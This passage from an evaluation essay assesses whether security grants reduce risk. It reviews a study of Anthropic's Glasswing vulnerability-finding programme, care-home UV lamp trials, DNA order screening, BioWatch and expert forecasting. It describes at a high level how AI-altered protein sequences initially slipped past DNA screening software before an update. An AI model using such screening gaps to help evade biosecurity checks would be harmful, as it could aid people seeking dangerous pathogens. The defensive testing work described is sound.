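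These measures include only flaws that someone has fixed and disclosed. If a company had a thousand unfixed flaws in a private queue, its published fixes could look just as prompt.

### Where the outside researchers went

Companies learn of many flaws from outside researchers, who are paid for each valid report. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, which the Glasswing firms' own teams were now using to search the same code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than expected, and about two and a half times as many as expected in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers were no more likely to stop altogether.

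The drop is tiny for an individual. Among the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code, it was about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Mosk acknowledges that part of the drop may be the end of an earlier decline.

The Glasswing firms did not run short of outside help, because newcomers more than replaced the people who left. Outside reports to these firms roughly tripled, while flaws credited to their own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. Only about a third of the total increase was credited to the firms' own teams, or two fifths with a looser definition. This makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to the model, which outsiders could not use. Some outsiders may have used public AI models, which were also improving.

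If the researchers who moved found more flaws in the comparison firms' code because of Glasswing, those firms benefited from a programme they had not joined, and the comparison understates what the programme achieved.

### Did attackers succeed less often?

To measure attacks, Mosk used catalogues from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the security firm VulnCheck, which record when someone first reported that attackers were using a flaw. He counted the flaws that attackers had used by the day they became public, within one month and within three months. For each period, he included only flaws that had been public for the whole period, since newer flaws would look safer just because attackers had had less time to use them.

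The table gives the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws in each category before the launch, followed by the change relative to each comparison group. The starting shares differ because the comparisons cover different periods.

| Attackers had used the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 1.2 per cent, down 0.8 points | 1.4 per cent, down 0.9 points |
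| Within one month | 1.4 per cent, down 0.9 points | 1.6 per cent, down 0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Within three months | 1.7 per cent, down 0.8 points (could be chance) | 1.9 per cent, down 1.2 points |

The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. All six estimates are downward, but the one-month result is clear in only one comparison and the three-month result only in the other. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", partly because the study has only 13 treated firms.

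The comparison with Chinese firms is also weak because the estimates depend on a handful of events in that group. Over the main study period, the catalogues record only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers used within three months of publication, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms. People notice attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after publication, whereas the first evidence of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products typically appears by the day of publication.

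### Fourteen in a thousand

Even a well-measured fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit would not show that attackers were doing worse. Suppose that firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent, within a month. If the firms then get a better tool and disclose 2,500 flaws, and attackers again exploit 14 within a month, the share falls by 60 per cent, to 0.56 per cent.

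If the number of exploited flaws stays the same and disclosures grow by a factor of g, the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited falls by 1 − 1/g. That share would fall by 54 per cent under Mosk's main estimate that disclosures grew by a factor of 2.19, and by 68 per cent under his estimate that they roughly tripled. He measured a fall of 65 per cent relative to Chinese firms, so extra disclosures could account for all of it.

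In a public tally of flaws that Anthropic found, the share that attackers had used also fell by a third, because the list grew longer. In late September, attackers had used 2 of 300 flaws (0.67 per cent), according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). By November, the figure was 2 of 442 (0.45 per cent), according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

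Mosk reports that the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers were already using or began using within three months, both before and after the launch. He concludes that the share of disclosed flaws used by attackers fell because the firms disclosed more flaws overall.

His estimates of the number of vulnerabilities exploited are too imprecise to rule out a real change. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number exploited within three months was about a third lower than expected, but the range implied by the standard error runs from a fall of 68 per cent to a rise of 38 per cent. The number exploited within one month was about 10 per cent higher than expected, and the range extends to more than a doubling.

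### Flaws that attackers had already found

The best reply to the dilution argument is that most of the fall came from zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. The chance that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms. Zero-days are especially dangerous because victims have no fix to install. One would also expect them to fall if the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

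But the same arithmetic applies to zero-days. At the pre-launch rates, about 12 of the 14 exploited flaws in the example would be zero-days. If the firms disclose 2,500 flaws and 12 are zero-days, the zero-day share falls from 1.2 to 0.48 per cent, again a drop of 60 per cent. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a model finds flaws by reading code. Adding thousands of flaws found this way would lower the zero-day share "almost mechanically", as Mosk puts it, even if the firms had found none of them before attackers did.

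The reply therefore does not answer the objection, though it does show that attackers were not using most of the extra flaws when the firms disclosed them. Fixing those flaws still prevents harm if attackers would have found them later, but showing that would require a fall in the number of zero-days, which hasn't happened so far.

It is probably too early to expect a fall in zero-day attacks. Attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before Project Glasswing launched, and they may have others in reserve. A fall would also be hard to detect, because the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month between them. The comparison with the 26 large firms covers April and May, when about eight would have appeared at the old rate. If access had halved that rate, an evaluator who knew the old rate exactly would have had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting the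 change, by the Poisson formula.

Attackers may also have limited time and staff. If they can use only six or seven of these firms' flaws a month and have hundreds to choose from, removing flaws they were not using may make no difference until useful ones become scarce.

The unchanged number is more useful for judging whether the programme did harm by showing attackers where the flaws were. Public exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw, increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but there was no visible wave of attacks on the extra flaws within three months. This is modestly reassuring, because the estimates do not rule out a moderate rise and some attacks come later.

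### What exploited flaws can measure

Counting exploited flaws is a better guide to risk than counting the flaws a tool finds, because it measures what attackers did. Catalogues of exploited flaws are public and dated, so an evaluator can check them without relying on the funder.

Like unweighted coverage, the count treats every flaw equally, so it could stay the same even if the harm changed greatly. It also would not show attackers switching to stolen passwords or to another company's products.

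Better defence, such as software that detects intruders, can also raise the count, because the Glasswing firms' own teams do some of the detecting. Mosk found a similar pattern using only the US agency's catalogue, which depends less on any one company's reports.

VulnCheck treats the low share of exploited flaws, 2 in 442, as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. The low share could equally mean that maintainers fixed dangerous flaws in time. An evaluator could try to separate these explanations by attacking saved copies of the unpatched software.

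### Flaws found but not disclosed or fixed

Companies may find many more flaws than they publish. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, of any severity, across his 13 firms. Some of the gap is due to delay, because companies normally wait for a fix before they publish. Some flaws may never appear in the register. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs but had no published flaws in April or May, perhaps because it can repair its own servers without asking customers to install anything.

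Anthropic's later claim is much larger. The Hacker News reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source work found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total had been rated high or critical. These figures come from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The public register has about 12,000 flaws for Mosk's 13 firms from April to October. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the larger number of partners, unpublished flaws or looser definitions.

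The partners' survey cannot be checked, but Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Its repair figures are much less encouraging than Mosk's figures for large companies. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said it was still early in the usual 90-day window, but also that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

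By 2 November, the ledger contained 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that 5,276 of these remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed, and that only 217 (4 per cent) counted as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had grown by almost 12,000 findings, while 15 of the fixes had appeared.

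The count of 217 repairs is probably too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs that it could trace to Anthropic, and people usually publish a CVE along with a fix. VulnCheck sells information about flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But even 442 repairs would be few compared with nearly 38,000 findings.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94 per cent of the findings reviewers have assessed were real. Maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 were not security flaws and 6 were minor, leaving 9 undecided. The two figures may describe different reports. Anthropic could not review everything by hand, so in October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. Curl's experience suggests that this moves much of the work of sorting out false alarms from a well-funded company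 to small projects.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. This is a fair complaint about the partners' totals, though publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. The government tests that Mosk cites do not support his view, at least for exploiting flaws. In one US test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the best public American rival scored 40.7.

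The ledger and Mosk's study can both be right about repairs, because Microsoft and Google pay people to fix their own code, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. This is a strong argument for funders to spend their next dollar on repairs. Anthropic committed 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source security groups, and it now says the bottleneck is checking and fixing flaws, not finding them.

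### Whether anyone installed the fixes

Mosk could see when a company issued a fix but not when anyone installed it. To learn how many people the fixes protect, an evaluator would need data from users' computers. Browser makers and security companies hold this data for some products.

The choice of firms also limits how far the results apply. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which had skilled security teams and would probably have bought similar tools soon. A small company given the same model might find many flaws but have nobody to fix them.

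The main benefit to those large firms may be a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Attackers could then use them to search for the same flaws. The value of early access depends on how many fixes reach users before then, and on how many of the remaining flaws attackers would have found.

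## Testing whether biological defences reduce risk

Mosk could measure attacks on software because catalogues record which flaws attackers have used. A similar record of biological attacks would be little help because there have been so few. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five, and those numbers are too small for an evaluator to compare attack rates before and after a defence. Evaluators therefore have to test a tool on the events it handles in an ordinary year.

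| Tool | What happens in an ordinary year | Usable test | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps that kill airborne germs | Colds, flu and Covid | Randomised trial | Efficacy in real use, against common infections |
| Screening of DNA orders | Almost entirely honest orders | Test sequences or test orders | How often the screen catches what it should |
| Detectors for a biological attack | Alarms, but no attacks | Laboratory tests and simulations | How sensitive the parts are; without a target to compare that with, only that the system is running |
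| Sequencing of sewage and travellers' swabs | New variants of common viruses | Comparison of dates | Days of warning |

### How a trial of cleaner air works

Researchers test ultraviolet lamps by randomly assigning whole care homes rather than individual residents, because residents of the same home share air and infect each other. One group of homes gets working lamps, and the other gets none or, better, identical-looking lamps that emit no ultraviolet. Staff in every home record infections using the same definition. The researchers then divide each group's infections by its bed-days (a bed-day is one resident in the home for one day) and compare the two rates. A rate ratio of 0.8 means the infection rate was 20 per cent lower with the lamps.

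Randomising buildings costs a lot of statistical power, because residents of the same home tend to fall ill together. The usual correction is the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of residents in each home, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 100 residents per home and a ρ of 0.03, the design effect is about 4, so twelve homes with 1,200 residents provide about as much evidence as 300 unconnected people. Many trials recover some of the lost evidence by crossing over, meaning each home spends one period with the lamps working and another without, so researchers can compare it with itself.

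### The Australian trial

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports PETRA, a randomised trial in four South Australian care homes with 380 beds. The researchers installed 179 commercial devices in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. The devices used conventional germicidal ultraviolet light, not far-UVC. Each home had two matched zones. One zone had the lamps on for six weeks while the other had them off, and after a two-week gap the zones swapped. The trial ran for 110 weeks, from August 2021 to November 2023.

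Residents caught 248 respiratory infections in the periods without the lamps and 227 in the periods with them. The best estimate is a 9 per cent fall in the infection rate (a rate ratio of 0.91), but the plausible range runs from 23 per cent fewer infections to 9 per cent more. The researchers had chosen the infection rate in advance as the measure they would judge the lamps by, and the difference was not statistically significant.

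A second analysis, which compared how fast cumulative infections grew, gave a more favourable result. Infections rose by 2.61 a week without the lamps and 2.29 with them, a significant difference of 12.2 per cent. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) led with this result when they presented the trial to medical readers in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*.

The 9 per cent figure deserves more weight than the week-by-week analysis, which the researchers chose after the trial had run longer than planned and which draws on largely the same infections. If 475 infections fell at random into two equal groups, a gap of 21 or more would appear about a third of the time. The week-by-week analysis also uses a running total, so a chance gap in one week carries into later weeks. The researchers' model corrects for some of this, but a gap that chance often produces is still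 not strong evidence.

These results do not show that the lamps failed. The researchers planned for an 89 per cent chance of detecting a halving of infections, which was a very optimistic effect to expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent fall, a trial would need about 3,500 infections, more than seven times as many as PETRA counted outside the gaps between periods. That would take about 30 similar homes over the same two years, and more after allowing for the clustering of infections in outbreaks.

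The design may also have hidden part of the effect. Residents and staff moved freely between the two zones, so someone infected in the unprotected zone's dining room could fall ill in the protected zone. Bedrooms had no lamps. Staff and residents knew when the lamps were on, which could have affected what they reported, and one home accounted for 55 per cent of the infections.

The researchers estimate that a 9 per cent fall would prevent 92 infections a year for every 1,000 residents. Their published rates imply about 73 ((2.37 − 2.17) × 365). Either reduction would be worthwhile where respiratory infections often lead to hospital admission, if the lamps are cheap enough and the effect is real.

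### Far-UVC in Denmark

Far-UVC lamps can shine directly into occupied rooms, so they might do better than conventional lamps, which can only treat air away from people. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes, with 635 residents in total, over six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and residents' rooms.

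| Group | Homes | Residents | Infections treated in hospital | Rate ratio, adjusted for age | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 10 | 470 | 600 | 1 | |
| Lamps in common rooms | 1 | 76 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Lamps in common and residents' rooms | 1 | 89 | 78 | 0.69 | 0.23 to 2.07 |

An 88 per cent fall in hospital-treated infections would be surprisingly large, and the lamps are probably not the main cause. The home with more lamps did much worse than the home with fewer. The count also includes urinary tract infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria, so ceiling lamps can do little to prevent them.

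The researchers did not assign homes to groups at random, and each lamp group had only one home, so nobody can separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. The home with the remarkable result had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other lamp home and half of the usual-care homes did so weekly. At least one of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps, and the trial was not publicly registered until April 2026, a year after it ended. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the results preliminary. They meant the study to show whether a proper trial was worth doing, and it is reasonable evidence for that purpose.

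### Two better-designed trials

Researchers in France and Canada have designed trials that avoid most of these problems. The French trial, RESPROTECT, put 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in the common areas of 12 nursing homes, according to its published plan, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. Every device is switched on, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet, so nobody in the building can tell which kind they have. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes to have working or blocked lamps in the first winter, then swapped them for the second, which ended in April 2026. The main outcome is severe respiratory infections, which matter more than mild ones but are rarer, so 12 homes may again be too few to detect a modest effect.

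The Canadian trial, described in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, randomly assigns neighbourhoods within care homes to receive either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that give only visible light. The researchers will compare infections over three years and then look at costs. They also screen for unusual signs of infection, such as sudden confusion, because very frail people often don't cough or run a fever. Infections can still spread between neighbourhoods in the same home, as they did between zones in Australia.

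Research Nova Scotia (2023), the province's research funder, announced an additional $1.1 million to test ultraviolet lamps in long-term care. Judged by the questions it could settle, this is a better use of money than many grants to build another lamp. It also fits Open Philanthropy's request that its Columbia grantees measure transmission as well as germs killed.

### What the trials imply for a pandemic

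Geraint Rogers, who worked on PETRA, thinks the technology could help to prepare for future pandemics, according to Flinders University's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections* (2025). Although the trial ran during Covid, it supports this view less than one might hope. Laboratories were so overstretched that many patients were never tested to identify their virus, so it is unclear whether the lamps worked better or worse against Covid than against colds.

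A small effect could still matter because infections multiply. If lamps in every indoor space cut the number of people each patient infects by 9 per cent, and nothing else changed, the tenth round of infections would be about 61 per cent smaller than without the lamps (1 − 0.91^10). If only a tenth of those spaces had lamps, and infections occurred evenly across all indoor spaces, the tenth round would be only about 9 per cent smaller. Both estimates assume that the initial 9 per cent figure is right, but the Australian results are also consistent with no effect.

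Care home residents spend nearly all day indoors with the same people, so lamps in common rooms might do more there than in an office, where staff can also catch the virus at home or on a train. A funder interested in pandemics would therefore want at least one large trial in schools or workplaces.

### Test sequences for DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to screen each order for genetic material linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. An evaluator can test the software by giving it a mix of ordinary sequences and ones it ought to catch, then counting how many of each it flags. A trial with real customers would be no use for this, because nearly all of them are honest. A company that has never sold to a terrorist may have excellent screening, or may never have had a terrorist as a customer.

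In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether DNA screening software could detect versions of proteins of concern that AI design tools had altered. They worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz. Microsoft's 2025 publication of the same title reports that thousands of the altered versions initially passed undetected. The researchers and the software's makers then wrote and deployed an update. In a second round, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, as Donlon reported for the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

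This evaluation was unusually useful because it revealed a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, the companies fixed it, and a second test measured the improvement. Few of the grants described earlier led to a repair that someone then tested.

The 97 per cent score is based on computer-predicted sequences, and it is unclear how well the proteins would work if someone made them. If most would not work, the 3 per cent that the software missed may include few real threats. The score also applies to the design tools of the time. An independent expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet will be a significant challenge. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the test whenever the design tools improve, using sequences that the software's makers have not seen.

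A screen can also score well by flagging too many orders. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest orders. For every million orders, staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the malicious one, and after a few thousand they might stop checking carefully. Evaluators should report both the share of dangerous orders caught and the share of honest orders flagged.

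### Test orders, and who screens

Testing screening software alone doesn't show how people use it. A supplier might have good software but not install the update, or its staff might approve a flagged order. Evaluators can check this by placing test orders, using harmless material and with the authorities' knowledge, and seeing what each supplier does.

Suppose an evaluator sends one test order to each of 50 randomly chosen suppliers, and 45 stop it. The evaluator would estimate that 90 per cent of suppliers screen effectively, with a plausible range from about 79 to 96 per cent. The five that filled the order matter most, because a dangerous buyer needs only one such supplier. The evaluator should tell those five their results privately, test them again a few months later, and publish the totals without names.

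The 2025 tests do not show what share of suppliers screen orders. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that DNA synthesis companies already use screening software, but gave no percentage. An evaluator needs that figure to estimate how much protection the software provides. For example, if suppliers handling 80 per cent of orders used a tool that caught 97 per cent of dangerous sequences, screening would catch about 78 per cent of dangerous orders (0.80 × 0.97), or fewer if buyers sought out the other suppliers.

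A 2023 US executive order encourages companies that sell DNA-making machines to screen their customers, according to James Diggans, who also co-wrote the study, in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Evaluators could test this screening too, by sending the companies enquiries from invented buyers, because a high score for order screening doesn't show whether machine sellers check their customers.

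### BioWatch

The United States has run BioWatch, a system for detecting biological attacks, since 2003, without good evidence that it would detect one. The Department of Homeland Security, which owns the system, installed the first collectors within 80 days of the president's announcement. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes about 600 devices, most of them outdoors, that draw air through filters in more than 30 areas. Workers collect the filters and take them to a laboratory, which tests for the DNA of a handful of dangerous organisms. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport four and laboratory testing eight, so officials might learn of an attack 36 hours after the germs reached a collector. The system cost nearly $87 million in the 2015 financial year.

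From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch raised 149 alerts, none of which was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. At the system's 2015 size, that is roughly one alert for every 17,600 filters, assuming one filter per collector per day. This is a low rate for a laboratory test, and some alerts were correct in the narrow sense that they detected organisms that live naturally in parts of the United States. But officials had to decide whether to treat each new alert as real, knowing that no earlier one had been linked to an attack or a public health threat.

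BioWatch's alerts can be measured, but the chance that it would detect an attack is much harder to estimate because there were no confirmed attacks to test it against. DHS told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to make 10,000 people ill. GAO found that in 12 years DHS had never worked out how sensitive the equipment would need to be to do that, so DHS had no standard for judging its test results.

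DHS had commissioned four main tests, three in test chambers and one in a laboratory, and GAO found that each left out something important about real use. The test of the whole system used killed versions of four of the five organisms that GAO counted, in air without the smoke and dust of a city. None of the tests covered a network of collectors spread across a city, which is what would have to detect an attack, and nobody can test such a network by releasing live anthrax over a city.

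DHS relied on computer simulations to fill the gap, but these had other purposes. One set modelled hypothetical systems with collectors in the best possible places. DHS used another set to decide where to put the real collectors, but the sensitivity figure in that set came from a 2004 test of one organism, on equipment that had since changed.

The second set also made the system look better by giving more weight to attacks that infect more people. In a hypothetical simulation of ten attacks, nine would infect 20,000 people each and one would infect 500,000. A system that detects only the largest misses nine of the ten attacks it was built to catch, but scores about 74 per cent when attacks are weighted by the number of people infected (500,000 ÷ 680,000). The weighting makes sense because the largest attack matters most, but GAO pointed out that it can't support a claim about detecting attacks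 that make 10,000 people ill.

GAO recommended that DHS not pay for upgrades until it knew what the existing system could do. DHS agreed, but GAO has since closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS has, however, become better at testing new equipment before buying it. It cancelled a set of enhancements in 2018 because they were neither feasible nor affordable, and in March 2024 it gave up on a replacement system after tests showed the technology was not ready. GAO reasonably counts those cancellations as progress, though they leave the old system in place.

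A later report by the department's Inspector General found that BioWatch monitored 6 of the 14 biological agents known to be threats, according to WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk*. The office that ran BioWatch accepted all four of its recommendations.

BioWatch was still running in 2026. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* offers up to $10 million for field work from May to July, in a programme that covers more than 30 metropolitan areas and still uses 24-hour filters and laboratory analysis. According to Legis1, which summarises congressional research, Congress agreed in the 2026 spending law to dismantle the office responsible for BioWatch. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that DHS has dispersed the office's work and staff among its other branches and expects the work to lose influence. The White House's 2027 budget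 proposal would still fund BioWatch, and AFCEA, a defence and security technology association, reports that it would put the office inside the government's cyber security agency.

BioWatch has operated in dozens of cities for more than 20 years, so an evaluator who considered only deployment would rate it a great success. But if it could not detect an attack, its records for a normal year would look the same as they do now. Years without an attack don't show that it works either, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation about rare disasters. Failure is easier to detect in some other defences, since a trial of a useless germicidal lamp would eventually produce a rate ratio close to 1, and a weak DNA screen would fail its test.

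GAO considered outdoor releases of killed organisms related to the target pathogens the most realistic way to test a system like BioWatch. A naval laboratory had already shown that BioWatch equipment could detect a harmless stand-in in the open air, but it did not systematically vary the amount, so the test could not show how small a release the system would detect. DHS could run a better test by releasing different amounts in a real city without telling the local laboratory, then counting how many releases the laboratory reports, much as an evaluator would place test orders for DNA.

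BioWatch may also have had unplanned benefits. An opinion piece in The Hill reports that Seattle's BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and credits that group with the first detection of Covid in the United States. The piece was written by a supporter of the office and relies on what local officials said. Even if the claim is right, regular meetings cost far less than a network of air filters.

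### Days of warning from sewage and travellers

Laboratories can also look for new threats by sequencing viruses in wastewater or in swabs from arriving travellers. New variants of common viruses keep appearing, so this kind of early warning, unlike BioWatch, can be tested regularly on real events. Evaluators can measure its lead time by comparing the date of the sequencing result with the date when a hospital or clinic first reported the same variant.

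The method is simple, but lead time is easy to overstate. It should be measured from the date officials received the result, since a sample taken on 1 March and sequenced on 20 March could not have provided a warning before 20 March. The comparison also has to include variants that clinics found first and those that sequencing missed. Suppose that sequencing beat the clinics by 14, 9 and 4 days for three variants, came 5 days late for a fourth and missed a fifth. Counting only the three successes gives an average lead of nine days. The median across all five is four days, with the missed variant ranked as the worst result.

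Earlier warning reduces harm only if officials act on it sooner. If infections double every four days, acting eight days earlier means acting when there are a quarter as many. But if officials would wait for hospital cases before acting, the extra eight days of warning change nothing. GAO made this point about BioWatch, noting that the benefits of faster detectors depend on how quickly others respond, which DHS mostly does not control. An evaluator should therefore also record what officials did after each warning, and on what date.

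## Putting a figure on risk reduction and deciding what to do with it

Evaluators usually have separate pieces of evidence, such as a count of users, an efficacy trial and a guess at what would have happened without the grant. Multiplying the figures from each gives an estimate of the harm the grant avoids each year.

Harm avoided per year = expected harm × share addressed × coverage × efficacy × (1 − share moved elsewhere) × additionality

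Expected harm is the average harm the threat would cause each year without the tool, including rare bad years. The share addressed is the part of that harm the tool is designed to prevent. The share moved elsewhere is the part of the prevented harm that attackers inflict on someone else instead.

For the invented £1 million grant, suppose that attacks on open-source software cost £100 million a year and memory errors cause 20 per cent of that, or £20 million. With coverage at 4 per cent, as in the earlier count of important projects, £800,000 of the harm would fall on projects that use the tool. If the tool prevents half of that, it avoids £400,000 of harm. If attackers shift 30 per cent of the prevented harm to other targets, the net reduction is £280,000. The grant's additionality was 50 per cent, so the harm avoided because of the grant is £140,000 a year.

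The tool was in use for six years and took the first three to reach 40 projects, so its 180 project-years of use equal 4.5 years at full coverage. Over the tool's life, the grant would avoid about £630,000 of harm, less than the grant cost.

If coverage rose to 40 per cent and nothing else changed, the grant would avoid £1.4 million a year. Doubling efficacy or additionality would only double the result, and neither can go above 100 per cent, but coverage could still grow 25-fold. The other inputs might change too, because a wider rollout would cost more and attackers facing fewer unprotected projects might switch methods.

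### From one number to a range

A single figure of £140,000 looks more certain than it is. The table gives a plausible range for each input.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | £100 million | £33 million to £300 million | Mostly judgement, with surveys of victims as a partial check |
| Share addressed | 20 per cent | 10 to 40 per cent | Partly measured, from catalogues of exploited flaws |
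| Coverage | 4 per cent | 2 to 8 per cent | Measured, though the result depends on installed repairs and on how the evaluator weights the projects |
| Efficacy | 50 per cent | 33 to 75 per cent | Measured, by attacking repaired and unrepaired copies; judgement for the most skilled attackers |
| Share moved elsewhere | 30 per cent | 2 to 50 per cent | Mostly judgement |
| Additionality | 50 per cent | 33 to 75 per cent | Measured if the funder drew lots or kept its rankings; otherwise judgement |

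No input is off by more than a factor of three, but the errors multiply. Errors in the first three inputs could together make the result 12 times too high or too low, and errors in all six could put it off by a factor of 38. The harm avoided could therefore be anywhere from £3,700 to £5.3 million a year.

Six errors in the same direction are unlikely if the inputs are unrelated. In that case, an evaluator can combine the factors like this:

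Overall factor = e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₆)²)

Here f is the factor by which each input could be wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. The overall factor of about 5 gives a range of £28,000 to £700,000 a year. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since an evaluator who is optimistic about one input tends to be optimistic about the others. To repay its cost, the grant would have to avoid about £222,000 a year at full coverage (£1 million ÷ 4.5). Since this is well inside the range, the foundation can't tell whether the money was well spent.

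Measuring coverage exactly would reduce the overall factor only from 5 to 4.3. Knowing the expected harm exactly would reduce it to 3.3, but that is much harder. The foundation doesn't need to know the expected harm to compare two tools against the same threat, because the £100 million appears in both estimates and cancels out.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Expert estimates can help when a harm is too rare to count, or when a funder has to decide before anyone can collect the data. They are a poor substitute for a test that would cost a few thousand pounds.

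An estimate can be checked only if the question specifies a date and a source that will settle it. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that many were too vague to judge. "Will at least 80 of the 1,000 listed projects use the tool on 1 March 2029?" has a definite answer, unlike "Will the tool make software much safer?"

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

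Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave the event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score for these was 0.217, modestly better than always saying 50 per cent. Events they had called more than 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were eight of these.

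Staff usually scored their own predictions, and many predictions were about milestones such as hiring or renewal. Skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to predicting disasters. Funders can invite outside checks by publishing their predictions, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does on its grant pages. GiveWell has also posted some on the forecasting site Metaculus, where outsiders can make their own forecasts.

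One study tested how well experts could predict the answer to a question close to biosecurity funding. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial with 153 novices to see whether AI models helped them with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts.

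| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but were furthest from the result, although the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help.

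The same 77 people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold gap. A funder who puts only the median into the formula hides that disagreement. After the forecasters learned the trial result and saw each other's answers, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the answers moved closer together. They may have converged because they learned something, or only because they copied one another.

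A funder can't soon check a forecast of a disaster that may never happen, but it can ask the same forecasters about things that will be known within a year or two, such as a trial result or a tool's coverage, and give more weight to the disaster forecasts of those who do well. In this study, the 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial put the outbreak risk at 0.18 per cent, which is lower than the group's median but not by enough to change many funding decisions.

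### Published estimates for biosecurity and AI

Published estimates of risk reduction tend to cover whole threats or very large programmes rather than single grants. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered a programme that would spend $250 billion over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards. Their formula is similar to the one above.

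Cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

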